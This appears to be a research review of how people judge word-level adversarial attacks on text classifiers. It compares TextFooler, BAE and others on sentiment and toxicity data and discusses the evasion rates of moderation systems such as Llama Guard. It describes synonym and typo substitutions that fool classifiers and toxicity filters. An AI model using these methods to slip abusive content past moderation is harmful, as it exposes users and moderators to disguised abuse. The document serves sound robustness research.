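Meng and Wattenhofer did collect that baseline. Their attack replaces words with WordNet synonyms, choosing those that move the review closest to the point where the classifier changes its answer. Typical changes are "great" to "smashing" and "tedious" to "wordy". The attack changed only about 3% of the words, or eight in an average review. Agreement with the reference label fell from 92% to 90%, a drop that could easily be chance.

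### When people write the attack

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, 43 workers on Mechanical Turk tried to make RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, misclassify IMDb reviews by replacing individual words. They were instructed to keep the meaning and grammar intact. The interface highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and showed how each round of changes affected its confidence. The workers succeeded on 83 of 170 reviews.

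A separate group on Prolific then rated the sentiment and found it preserved in 58% of the workers' successful attacks, compared with 82% to 93% for four algorithms attacking the same reviews. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since the 95% interval for the workers' rate runs from about 47% to 68%. The workers' changes also moved the average rating by 1.15 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 for TextFooler's.

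People were worse than algorithms at preserving the sentiment, possibly because they more often substituted words that carry sentiment themselves. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) checked the substitutions against a list of such words. In successful attacks, 24% of the words that people put in were on the list, compared with 14% for TextFooler and 5% for BAE. However, the analysis covers only texts whose sentiment was preserved, so it can't show directly why the sentiment changed in the others.

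The interface may also have encouraged reversals. It showed workers whether they had changed the classifier's answer but not whether they had changed the reviewer's opinion. Workers who got stuck could still change the classifier's answer by making the review itself more positive or negative.

### Nine attacks under the same conditions

Dyrmishi and colleagues offer the best comparison of attacks, because the same participants judged texts from all nine. The attacks targeted classifiers based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

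| Attack | Answers | Gave the reference label |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | 88 | 87.5% |
| Kuleshov | 205 | 86.8% |
| TextFooler | 192 | 85.9% |
| FGA | 101 | 84.2% |
| PWWS | 226 | 74.8% |
| BERTAttack | 194 | 71.1% |
| PSO | 222 | 63.5% |
| BAE | 233 | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 195 | 55.4% |

The first four rates don't differ significantly from the 88.8% for unaltered texts, though losses of a few points could have gone undetected. The other five are clearly lower. For BAE and CLARE, the answers matched the reference label only slightly more often than random guessing would.

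The study's main figure, that people would label 28% of altered texts differently, is an average over attacks whose rates vary widely. Without BAE and CLARE it would be 22%. An attack's own rate is a better guide to how far to trust it.

The source of the replacement words seems to matter more than the search method. FGA, IGA and PSO all use evolutionary searches, but FGA and IGA find replacements with word embeddings, while PSO uses a database that breaks words into units of meaning. PSO's rate is more than 20 points lower than those of FGA and IGA. The three attacks that use a language model to fill a gap (BERTAttack, BAE and CLARE) all did worse than the embedding-based attacks.

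### The claim that 90% are invalid

*Adversarial GLUE* reports a much higher failure rate. According to its abstract, around 90% of adversarial examples either change the meaning or mislead human annotators. You and Lowd (2022), in *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration*, cite this figure as evidence that automated attacks work poorly. But human annotators never saw most of the rejected examples.

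The researchers first ran two automatic filters. One kept only examples that also fooled two other classifiers, and the other removed word-level examples with more than 15% of their words changed. Together they removed around 60% to 80% of the examples. Failing to fool another classifier doesn't indicate whether a person would read the same sentiment in the text.

Mechanical Turk workers who had correctly labeled at least 17 of 20 practice examples read the texts that were left. Around 30% to 40% of the remaining examples failed because fewer than four of five workers agreed on a label, and around 20% to 30% failed because the agreed label differed from the original. If both figures are shares of the texts the workers read, 30% to 50% passed.

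That rate is still low, but the four-of-five rule is strict, and the figures cover five tasks, only one of which is sentiment. Some of the attacks also rewrite whole sentences. For TextFooler on SST-2, filtering reduced the success rate from 95% to 9%, but this doesn't mean that only a tenth of TextFooler's successes preserved the sentiment.

### TextFooler in three studies

TextFooler appears in three of the studies with very different results:

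| Study | Texts | Target classifier | Attack success rate | Sentiment preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozes and colleagues (2021) | IMDb | RoBERTa | 99% | 93% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Reviews of up to 50 words | DistilBERT | Not reported | 85.9% |
| Asthana and colleagues | IMDb | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet | 51% | 41% |
| Asthana and colleagues | SST-2 | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet | 94% | 43% |

The two low rates come from TCAB, the collection of attacks by Asthana and colleagues. They are based on only about 45 IMDb reviews and 90 SST-2 passages, but the upper limits of their 95% intervals are 56% and 53%, still far below the other two rates.

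The highest and lowest rates both come from IMDb, so the choice of dataset can't explain the gap. The kind of text did matter in *LBA*, where four of five attacks preserved the sentiment about 20 points more often in IMDb reviews than in single sentences from Rotten Tomatoes. TextFooler's rates in TCAB show no such advantage for long reviews, which is a reason to doubt them.

The 41% is even stranger given that the IMDb classifiers read only the first 128 tokens of each review, and the average review has 231 words. Changing later words would not have helped TextFooler fool the classifier, so the workers should have seen about half of an average review unchanged, including the verdict that many reviews state at the end.

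Differences between target classifiers are far too small to explain a gap of 50 points. TCAB also included RoBERTa, and its preservation rate over all attacks and datasets was 65.4% for RoBERTa, 68.6% for XLNet and 68.9% for BERT.

All three studies ran TextFooler from the TextAttack software library. Asthana and colleagues stopped each attack after 500 queries to the classifier, which probably explains the lower success rate on IMDb. In the study by Mozes and colleagues, successful attacks that preserved the sentiment took 515 queries on average. A limit of 500 should mostly exclude reviews that need many changes, which would make the remaining texts easier to read, so it should have raised the preservation rate.

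Heavy alteration doesn't explain the difference either. About a third of the TextFooler answers that Dyrmishi and colleagues collected were about texts with 35% to 40% of their words changed, but the overall rate was still 85.9%.

The studies treated neutral ratings differently. Asthana and colleagues counted sentiment as not preserved when a text's median rating was 3 (neutral), while Mozes and colleagues excluded texts with a mean rating of exactly 3, about 7% of all those they collected ratings for. If the same share of TextFooler's texts was excluded, counting them as failures would lower its preservation rate from 93% to about 87%.

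Leaving out neutral texts would raise the 41% to 93% only if 56% of the texts had a median rating of 3. Nearly all the failures would then have to be neutral, which is hard to believe because IMDb reviews are strongly worded.

The most likely remaining explanation is differences in the quality of the workers' answers. Dyrmishi and colleagues used two attention checks on Prolific, and their workers scored 88.8% on unaltered texts. In the study by Mozes and colleagues, average ratings of unaltered reviews correlated at 0.89 with the dataset labels. TCAB has no comparable figure.

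Mechanical Turk sometimes produced good answers. Meng and Wattenhofer got 92% there in 2020. But a later study by You and colleagues found that majority votes of Mechanical Turk workers were right on only 52% of unaltered SST-2 passages. Two of that study's three researchers also worked on TCAB.

### Could the TCAB workers have ignored the texts?

Asthana and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 5,581 altered texts. Three of the six datasets contain sentiment texts, and the other three contain online comments that a classifier labels as toxic or non-toxic. Workers rated toxicity on a similar five-point scale, where 5 meant "strongly toxic". About 81% of the toxic comments kept their label, but only about 51% of the sentiment texts did.

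If these figures are accurate, a plausible explanation is that changing a single word can reverse the sentiment of a review much more easily than it can stop a comment from being abusive. An abusive comment often contains several insults, so it stays abusive when an attack disguises one of them. In one example from Wikipedia, BAE replaced "moron" and fooled the classifier, but the comment still called people "fools" with "no brains".

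Workers who never read the texts could have produced nearly the same figures. Suppose that each worker picks 4 or 5 with a probability of 68%, whatever the text says, and otherwise picks 1 or 2. The median of five ratings is above 3 if at least three workers pick 4 or 5:

$$P(\text{median} > 3) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.68^k\, 0.32^{5-k} \approx 0.81$$

The researchers attacked only comments that were originally toxic, so the correct answer was always in the upper half of the scale. Workers with this habit would therefore seem to find the label preserved in 81% of the comments.

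For sentiment, the correct answer is in the upper half only if the original was positive. The same habit gives a rate of 81% for positive originals and 19% for negative ones, which averages to 50% if the two are equally common. The measured rates were 52.4% for IMDb and 50.7% for SST-2.

This calculation is an inference from the published figures and doesn't show what the workers did. It also leaves out the neutral option, 3. If workers picked 3 in 10% of cases and 1 or 2 in 22%, the rate for sentiment would fall to 44%, and some workers would need to have read the texts to reach the measured rates. The calculation doesn't apply to the third sentiment dataset, tweets about climate change, because some of its originals are neutral. The published figures for that dataset are also not quite consistent, since the overall rate is 48.3% but the rates for the twelve attacks average about 53%.

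The results of You and colleagues make such a habit more believable. If each worker had chosen one particular label 68% of the time, at least six of seven would have agreed on about 59 of the 199 unaltered texts, not far from the actual 69.

### Evidence that some workers read the texts

If the crowd workers had labeled the texts without reading them, and the original labels were balanced, their labels should have matched the original sentiment about 50% of the time for every attack in TCAB. Two attacks are far from that rate, with BAE at 31% on SST-2 and DeepWordBug at 80% on IMDb. For any one attack, chance would produce a deviation that large in fewer than one in a thousand samples. The directions also make sense, since BAE often inserts words with the opposite meaning and DeepWordBug only adds typos.

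However, these two rates could arise even if the workers read nothing, provided the originals were unevenly split between positive and negative. Many attacks succeed more often on originals of one sentiment, and the researchers sampled each attack's successes at random, so the samples could be uneven too. Under the 68% habit, BAE's rate would be 31% if about four in five of its originals were negative. DeepWordBug's would be 80% if nearly all of its originals were positive, or somewhat fewer allowing for sampling error. Typos like DeepWordBug's could plausibly push a classifier mostly towards one label.

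The toxic comments avoid this problem because all the originals have the same label. If workers had noticed differences between attacks, the rates should vary more than chance alone would produce. The rates for the 35 combinations of attack and dataset range from 73% to 89%. With about 90 texts each, that is almost exactly the spread expected if every true rate were 81%. Still, DeepWordBug averages 85% and BAE 77%, and DeepWordBug also scored higher than BAE on sentiment. The gap is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce, but it is less convincing because these two attacks were chosen after seeing the results.

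Some rates are hard to explain if most workers were reading the texts. VIPER only replaces letters with similar-looking ones, such as accented versions, so a reader should have little trouble with the text. Yet its rate on IMDb was 35%, the lowest of any attack on that dataset.

The most likely explanation is a mixture of careful and careless answers. This would pull the sentiment rates towards 50% but leave a few real differences visible. It also means the 81% for toxic comments isn't good evidence that attacks preserve toxicity.

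Splitting the sentiment results by original label would be a simple test. If the habit explains the results, the preservation rate should be about 81% for positive originals and 19% for negative ones. If the workers were reading carefully, we would have no reason to expect such a large gap. Asking similar workers to rate the unaltered texts would be a better test, but it would require new data.

### Which findings hold up

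Five attacks appear in at least two of the studies, all run from the same library:

| Attack | Mozes and colleagues (2021), IMDb | Dyrmishi and colleagues, short reviews | TCAB, IMDb | TCAB, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | – | 87.5% | – | 62% |
| TextFooler | 93% | 85.9% | 41% | 43% |
| FGA | 86% | 84.2% | 57% | 48% |
| PSO | 82% | 63.5% | 49% | 52% |
| BAE | 82% | 55.4% | 45% | 31% |

BAE is last or tied for last in three of the four columns. In the other, IMDb in TCAB, TextFooler did slightly worse. BAE's 82% is still a fairly good rate, and the gap between 82% and 55.4% may partly reflect the length of the texts.

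The examples show why BAE would do badly. It changed "a bad sign" to "a good sign" in an example from You and Lowd, and "never manages" to "still manages" in a review quoted by Asthana and colleagues.

TextFooler and FGA, a faster version of the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, both use counter-fitted embeddings. Of the algorithms, they have the two highest rates in the first column, and they are close to the unaltered texts in the second. TextFooler also did best in the 2020 study by Xu and colleagues, though at 69% it was well below their baseline. TCAB is the only study here that puts TextFooler near the bottom, and its answers are the least trustworthy, so the other studies probably give a better idea of TextFooler's ranking.

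Among the five attacks in the table, IGA has the highest rate in both studies that include it. Yet IGA is also the attack that turned "amateurish" into "enthusiastic", so one example is a poor basis for judging an attack.

The evidence that typos preserve sentiment better than word substitutions is weaker. In TCAB, three attacks that introduce typos (DeepWordBug, Pruthi and the TextAttack version of TextBugger) have preservation rates of 58% to 67% on SST-2, compared with about 52% for the average attack. But another version of TextBugger, which also replaces whole words, has a rate of only 50%. *Adversarial GLUE* adds some support, since workers agreed with each other much more about TextBugger's texts than about TextFooler's.

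The problem hasn't gone away in recent work, as the volunteers' rates of 63% to 70% on Rotten Tomatoes in *LBA* show.

Singh and Brownlee (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, describe a newer evolutionary attack called GAversary. It changes almost twice as many words as the two methods they compare it with, and its texts are slightly less similar to the originals. It takes replacement words from GloVe, a set of word embeddings, so it may well reverse the sentiment of some reviews unless those embeddings are counter-fitted.

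## What a preservation rate says about attacks and classifiers

Researchers often use preservation rates to support further claims, for example that a classifier is more robust than its accuracy under attack suggests. Most of these claims need more evidence than the rate provides.

### Low rates and robust classifiers

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) tests four attacks, TextFooler, PWWS, BERTAttack and BAE, on BERT classifiers of news items and Yelp reviews. It estimates that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks were invalid and concludes that BERT is much more robust than research on attacks suggests.

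Their estimate comes from single substitutions. For each attack, Mechanical Turk workers saw 100 substitutions in short pieces of text and rated from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the meaning. A substitution counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"), and an attack was valid only if all its substitutions were. If a share $q$ of substitutions is valid and a share $p(i)$ of successful attacks makes $i$ substitutions, then

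$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i.$$

For TextFooler, $q$ was 24%. An attack that replaces one word is therefore valid 24% of the time, and one that replaces three words 1.4% of the time. The estimated share of valid attacks among all of TextFooler's successes was about 4%.

This standard is much stricter than sentiment preservation. A review fails if one replacement out of ten is a poor synonym, even if every reader still considers it negative. When Dyrmishi and colleagues asked about sentiment, 85.9% of the answers for TextFooler's texts matched the reference label. In those cases the classifier was wrong, even if the attack changed the meaning in other ways.

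A low preservation rate for sentiment supports the argument better, but only partly. In the earlier example, the attack fools the classifier on 900 of 1,000 reviews, so the accuracy under attack is 10%. But the attack preserves the sentiment in only 540 of those 900, so only 540 are demonstrated errors. The conclusion follows if "more robust than reported" means "fewer demonstrated errors".

Robustness usually means more than that. Let $S(x)$ be all the altered versions of a review $x$ that the attack may produce. The classifier is robust on $x$ if

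$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x) \text{ with } h(x') = y.$$

An attack typically returns one version that changes the classifier's answer. If people reject that version, other versions that also change the answer may still be valid. In the example, the classifier could be robust on anywhere from none to 460 of the reviews.

The number of versions of a text that word substitutions can produce grows exponentially with the text's length, as Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. If ten words have five alternatives each, there are $6^{10}$ versions, or about 60 million.

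There is also evidence that attacks miss valid examples. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* introduced a sentence encoder for attacks and measured their "real" success rate, which takes into account whether the meaning survives. This rate was 1.2 to 5.1 times as high with the new encoder as with the encoders that attacks normally use. Morris and colleagues still fooled BERT on 5% to 14% of reviews after tightening TextFooler's thresholds. A direct test would be to resume the search whenever people reject a text and show them the next version that fools the classifier.

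Jia and colleagues trained classifiers to limit the worst error that any combination of replacements with similar words could cause. On IMDb, these classifiers were 75% accurate under adversarially chosen substitutions, compared with 8% for normally trained ones. This training assumes that every permitted substitution preserves the label. If some substitutions reverse the sentiment, the classifier learns to ignore a real change of opinion.

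A low preservation rate can even be a sign of a good classifier. If a classifier always agreed with readers, an attack could change its answer only by changing theirs, and the preservation rate would be zero. *SemRoDe* (2024) gives an example consistent with this. TextFooler fooled an ordinary BERT classifier by changing an actress's "juicy role" to a "fecund role". A version trained to resist attacks was fooled only when the role had become a "momentous, juicy liability", which a reader might well take as criticism. The valid success rate is therefore a better measure for comparing classifiers, because it also reflects how often the attack works.

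None of these rates measures how well a classifier handles unusual wording that occurs naturally. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) measure both whether adversarial examples exist and how common they are. They use the frequency to explain why a few chosen substitutions can fool BERT even though it handles real-world noise well.

### Training on altered texts

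Adversarial training adds altered texts to the training data, usually with the labels of the originals. If the attack has reversed the sentiment, the label is wrong. For example, "The acting is enthusiastic" would be labeled a negative review. This is the main reason to think such texts are useless for training.

In 2021, Xu and colleagues tested adversarial training. They used HotFlip or TextFooler in the strong setting to make one altered copy of each training review, added the copies to the training data, and then attacked the retrained classifiers. They also trained a classifier together with a version of their own generator. The table gives each classifier's accuracy.

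| Test texts | Original classifier | Trained with HotFlip | Trained with TextFooler | Trained with generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.8% | 96.6% | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| HotFlip attack | 75.3% | 61.2% | 80.1% | 97.1% |
| TextFooler attack | 73.6% | 66.4% | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| TYC attack | 75.3% | 69.5% | 73.1% | 76.0% |
| Generator attack | 74.0% | 83.2% | 86.3% | 90.0% |

Training on HotFlip's texts made the classifier more vulnerable to HotFlip, while training on TextFooler's texts helped slightly against TextFooler. Xu and colleagues suspect that HotFlip's low-quality examples added noise, and wrong labels could well be a source of it. If "awful" often replaces "awesome" in reviews still labelled positive, the classifier learns to rely less on "awful".

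But the experiment can't show that wrong labels were the cause, because HotFlip's texts were also less fluent and less similar to the originals than TextFooler's. The two sets may also have had similar numbers of wrong labels. Each attack fooled the original classifier on less than a quarter of reviews, so most of the added copies were presumably failed attempts, which usually keep their sentiment. In the 2020 crowd study, 27% of answers about HotFlip's successful attacks and 21% about TextFooler's gave the opposite sentiment. Multiplying these figures by the success rates suggests that about 6% of HotFlip's copies and 5% of TextFooler's both fooled the classifier and reversed the sentiment. Such a small difference is unlikely to explain the 19-point gap between the two retrained classifiers under HotFlip's attack.

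Noise alone doesn't easily explain the other results either. Training on HotFlip's texts raised accuracy under the generator's attack by nine points and hardly affected accuracy on unaltered reviews.

Wrong labels also affect the test itself, because a classifier that correctly recognises a reversed sentiment is counted as wrong, which lowers its accuracy under attack. The crowd workers read only texts that had fooled the original classifier, so their answers don't show how often this happened with the retrained classifiers.

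To isolate the effect of wrong labels, researchers could have people label HotFlip's altered training texts and then train three classifiers. The first would train on all the texts with their original labels, the second only on texts whose sentiment hadn't changed, and the third on all the texts with corrected labels. The training sets should be the same size.

The third classifier might well do best. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) discusses edits that change the label as well as edits that preserve it. When labeled "positive", "the acting is enthusiastic" is useful alongside the original because the pair shows which word determines the sentiment. The reversed text is harmful only if it keeps the old label.

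Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) later tested filtering on toxic comments in *TaeBench*. They collected altered comments from 25 versions of attacks and used programs to remove duplicates and texts that were ungrammatical, sounded unnatural or no longer seemed toxic. Human annotators judged 89% of a sample toxic before filtering and 94% afterwards. The researchers then trained two toxicity detectors on filtered texts or on an equal number of unfiltered ones. The table shows how many altered toxic comments each detector missed.

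| Detector | No altered texts in training | Unfiltered texts | Filtered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 75.0% | 16.6% | 14.6% |
| detoxify | 54.3% | 22.9% | 23.3% |

Adding altered texts to the training data produced nearly all the improvement. Filtering those texts made little difference, even though the test comments had passed the same filter, which should have favoured the detectors trained on filtered texts.

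This is still a weak test of the effect of wrong labels, because the altered texts made up only about an eighth of the training data. Filtering reduced the share of wrong labels in the whole set from roughly 1.4% to 0.7%, and it also removed other faults.

The balance of the added texts mattered more than whether they had been filtered. With only toxic altered texts added, detoxify wrongly flagged about 23% of altered harmless comments, up from 1.6%, with or without filtering. Adding harmless altered comments in equal proportion reduced this to 4%.

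Hauser and colleagues found that training on even loose word replacements can make a classifier harder to attack. They trained BERT on copies of Yelp reviews in which they had replaced important words with somewhat similar ones, favouring the less similar candidates and keeping the original labels. TextFooler's success rate fell from 90.5% to 29.8%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by only 0.2 points. The replacements came from counter-fitted embeddings, so they probably reversed the sentiment of few reviews. The result suggests that training texts for a sentiment classifier needn't preserve the exact meaning, but it doesn't show that mislabelled texts are useful.

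Preserving meaning matters more in machine translation than in sentiment classification, because almost any change to the meaning of the source text makes the reference translation wrong. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) found that adversarial training for translation was more effective when the changes to the text better preserved its meaning.

### Sentiment without meaning

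A high preservation rate shows that people can still tell whether the reviewer was pleased, but not that they learn the same things from the review. For example, *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) reprints a review of a film "hampered by its predictable plot and paper thin supporting characters". TextFooler's version is "restrained by its predictable conspiring and paper lean favours qualities".

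Most readers would probably still call this negative, since the film is still "predictable". But the complaint about the supporting characters is gone, and the end of the sentence makes no sense. The criticism is also weaker, because "restrained" can be a compliment in a film review.

In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, four attacks had preservation rates close to the baseline for unaltered texts, but their other ratings were much less impressive:

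| Attack | Gave the reference label | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Suspected alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |

On the meaning scale, 2 stood for "somehow" and 3 for "almost". Participants saw the two versions side by side for this question, which may have made them stricter.

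Sentiment and meaning are still related. BAE and CLARE had the lowest preservation rates and the lowest ratings for meaning (1.7 each). Reversing a review's opinion changes its meaning, so a low preservation rate is good evidence that an attack damages meaning, but a high rate is much weaker evidence that an attack preserves it, as Kuleshov's results show.

One cause is that attacks replace words with synonyms for the wrong sense. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) criticises attacks that take synonyms from WordNet without checking which sense of a word the sentence uses. TextFooler doesn't use WordNet, but it makes the same mistake when it changes a film's "plot" to "conspiring", which is related only to "plot" in the sense of a secret plan. Such a mistake can make the reviewer's reasons unintelligible without changing the verdict.

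Whether a change of subject matters depends on how people use the reviews. A restaurant that only counts positive and negative reviews is unaffected if a complaint about the soup becomes a complaint about the parking, but the altered review would mislead an owner who wants to know what to fix.

### Attacks that readers notice

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes two ways a change to a text can be imperceptible. The altered text can look almost the same as the original, as with a small typo, or mean the same thing, as with a good synonym.

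Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that an attack is no real threat if readers get a different message from the text or suspect that a computer has altered it. Fake news, for instance, has to get past a detector and then convince people. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) had earlier made a similar point, accepting invalid words and grammar mistakes only in texts meant to make a model more robust.

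Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) disagree in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*. Someone who wants to get an insult past a filter needs the victim to understand it, but the spelling can look strange. They therefore put preserving the message first and treat keeping the changes small and the text fluent as secondary.

Obvious changes to a text can preserve its message well. In one study, three annotators rated how well altered toxic texts kept their abusive meaning, on a scale from 0 to 2. A simple method modelled on how real users disguise such messages scored 1.98, even though it made by far the largest changes. TextFooler scored 0.87 and BERTAttack 0.35.

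The two positions are closer than they seem. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better if they read naturally, and Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the threat. The answer changes with who reads the text and what the attacker wants:

| Situation | Must the message survive? | Does it matter if readers notice? |
|---|---|---|
| An insult meant for its victim | Yes | Not much |
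| An insult that a human moderator also checks | Yes | Yes, because the moderator may remove it |
| A fake review meant to influence customers | Yes | Yes, because they may distrust it |
| A test of a classifier, with no attacker | Yes | Only if the test should resemble normal use |

An attacker has little need for an adversarial example if no person will read the review. They can simply write a positive review if they want a program to count it as positive.

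Chen and colleagues also object that much of the research tests attacks on sentiment, which they don't consider a security task. Fake reviews are a partial counterexample. An attack can also be worth studying even if it isn't a practical threat. *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models* draws this distinction for adversarial examples in general.

How often readers notice an attack depends on how researchers ask. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues suspected alteration in 60% of altered texts and 21% of originals. Tonni and colleagues asked people to rate their suspicion from 1 to 5. If only a 4 or 5 counts as suspicious, people suspected 27% of altered texts and 17% of originals. If any rating above 1 counts, the figures are 71% and 61%. The lower cut-off raises both figures by 44 points, so the difference between altered and original texts stays at 10 points.

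That difference is much smaller than the 39 points in the other study, perhaps because Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included many heavily altered texts. How suspicious a text looks also isn't closely tied to whether it preserves the sentiment. Tonni and colleagues found that raters were more suspicious of texts from the typo attack Pruthi than of those from TextFooler, although a typo usually leaves the reviewer's opinion clear.

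### Beyond short English reviews

Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that their results cover only sentiment in short English texts. Attacks seem to alter factual claims more easily than sentiment, judging by the low human ratings in the fact-checking competition.

Results for toxicity vary widely. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, annotators judged 89% of unfiltered altered comments still toxic, while TextFooler averaged less than half the maximum score in the test by Chen and colleagues. This may be partly because two thirds of the comments in the first study came from attacks that could change at most a tenth of the words. Annotators in the two studies also answered different questions, which matters because a comment can remain toxic after losing much of its original abuse.

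Other languages need their own tests. In Turkish, for example, "beğendim" means "I liked it" and "beğenmedim" means "I didn't like it", so adding two letters inside a word can reverse a review. Typo attacks might therefore be less likely to preserve sentiment in Turkish than in English. The word lists behind counter-fitted embeddings are also less complete in many languages other than English.

Preservation rates are hardest to apply to current language models because most of the rates come from attacks on older classifiers such as LSTMs and BERT. An attack on a stronger model will usually have to change more of the text. A stronger model should also agree with readers more often, so a larger share of the successful attacks will be ones that changed the sentiment. Both effects would lower the preservation rate even though the model is better.

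Researchers can reuse one set of human-checked texts to compare models. Zhu and colleagues generated altered comments by attacking smaller classifiers, filtered them, and ran them through several moderation systems. On the Wikipedia comments, Llama Guard missed 77% and OpenAI's moderation service missed 22%. NeMo Guardrails, running on GPT-3.5, missed 9% but also flagged 60% of altered harmless comments.

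These systems date from 2024 or earlier, and current models are much stronger. A fixed set of texts also can't show what an attack designed for a particular model would find. Measuring preservation rates for current models requires running new attacks on them and having people read the resulting texts.
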